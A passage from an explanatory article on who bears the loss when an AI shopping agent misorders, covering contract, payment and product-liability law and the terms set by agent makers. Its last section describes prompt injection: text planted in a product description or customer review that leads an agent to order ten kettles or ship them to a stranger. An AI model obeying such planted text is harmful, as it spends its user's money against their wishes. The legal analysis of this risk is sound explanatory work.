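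The first difficulty is that the agent, not the individual, made the mistake. The user asked for one kettle, and the user's own software changed the quantity to ten. A court might treat the agent's error as the user's, just as it treats the agent's order as the user's, but the Act's wording doesn't say so. The second difficulty is that most checkout pages list the quantity and let the buyer change it, which gives the buyer a chance to correct errors, as the Act requires. If the agent stops before payment, the user may catch the mistake, but the stop also strengthens the shop's case if the user misses it. A user who pays for ten without reading the page will almost certainly lose on this point.

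If the buyer can't get out of the contract that way, the ordinary law of mistake applies. If only the buyer was mistaken, they can usually get out only in limited circumstances, for example if the seller had reason to know of the mistake. An order for ten kettles could come from an office or a small hotel, so the shop has little reason to suspect a mistake. It would have more reason to suspect one if the order were for 10,000.

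In practice, many shops will take the kettles back anyway. A consumer in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though not perishable goods. Ten pizzas are a harder case than ten kettles on both continents, because the restaurant has already cooked them for an order that looked real, and nobody can return them.

In 2024, the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

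Under this rule, the user would probably still owe for ten kettles, because the shop couldn't tell that anything was wrong. But if the agent identifies itself and the customer has never bought more than one of anything, a court might expect the shop to ask before sending ten. This gives customers a reason to want agents that identify themselves, and it gives shops a reason not to examine orders closely.

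One scholar at the Fudan seminar proposed a rule that would treat what an agent expresses on its user's instructions as the user's own declaration, with possible exceptions for public safety and for major personal or property interests. Li Shigang of Fudan University objected that people disagree about what counts as major, and that a vague exception would make transactions less secure. The rule also wouldn't cover an agent that orders ten kettles when told to order one, because that agent isn't following its instructions.

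### Getting the money back from the bank

American payment law protects people well against thieves but much less against their own AI agents. For debit cards and bank transfers, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's losses from unauthorized payments. The limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning it is missing. A payment is unauthorized if a person other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

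An order for ten kettles doesn't fit this definition easily. An agent may not count as another person, and even if it did, the customer let it use the card. Under the official interpretation of these rules, a customer who gives someone a card is fully liable when that person exceeds the authority given, until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. If a man lends his sister a debit card to buy one kettle and she buys ten, he has to pay for all ten. There is no obvious reason to treat an agent more generously.

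Credit cards offer slightly more protection. The law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if whoever used the card had apparent authority, which an agent with a saved card may well have. Customers can also dispute a charge for goods they didn't accept. Someone whose agent mistakenly ordered nine kettles could refuse delivery and try this, though the shop would reply that it sent what the order specified.

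### What the makers accept

The user's remaining option is to seek the money from the company that made the agent. Google holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes. OpenAI's consumer terms, as they stood in 2025, capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was higher. Even with a valid claim, someone using a free account could therefore recover at most $100 of the $270 spent on the nine extra kettles.

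These terms bind only the user and the maker, not the shop or a restaurant left with ten uncollected pizzas. Consumer law can also override unfair terms. But a user who sued for negligence would face another obstacle, because American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, cover software but also exclude purely financial losses. They could cover the loss of family photos deleted by a faulty agent, but not the cost of extra kettles it bought.

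This result is hard to defend as policy. The maker can reduce such errors more cheaply than anyone else, for instance by checking the quantity against the request before ordering, yet it bears almost none of their cost. If makers had to refund clear mismatches between the request and the order, they would have a strong reason to add that check. Users would then have an incentive to claim they had asked for one item when they had asked for ten, but the maker could check such claims against its record of the request.

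### When a stranger wrote the order

The answers can change if the agent ordered ten kettles because of planted text, and who wrote that text matters a great deal.

If the seller put the instruction in its own product description, it should lose, because it caused the mistake and so knew the customer hadn't meant to order ten. American contract law doesn't let a seller benefit from its own deception, and the UNCITRAL rule leads to the same result.

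If an unrelated person wrote the text in a customer review, the shop received an ordinary order and had no reason to doubt it, so the contract may well stand. The customer would then have to pursue the reviewer, who is probably impossible to find. The customer could also argue that the shop should have removed the review, which would be more convincing if others had already complained about it.

Payment law might help the customer more here than with a simple mistake. Suppose the text made the agent send the kettles to the stranger's address. The customer got no benefit and never gave the stranger any authority. The customer could argue that the stranger started the payment, using the agent as a thief might use a stolen card. The bank would answer that the stranger never had the card, and that the payment came from software the customer trusted with it. When a fraudster tricks a customer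 into making a transfer, American law generally treats the payment as authorized. A court would have to decide whether tricking the customer's agent is more like tricking the customer or stealing the card.

The customer may also have a better claim against the maker. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the Assistant's actions, and a maker that knew its agent often obeyed planted text would find it harder to argue that the loss was unforeseeable. But the customer would have to prove that the text caused the order. The review may have disappeared by then, and the best evidence would be the screenshots the agent took before checkout. Chi wants makers to keep complete logs of what their agents do. ByteDance promises to delete the screenshots when the task ends, which protects the customer's privacy but could destroy the evidence.
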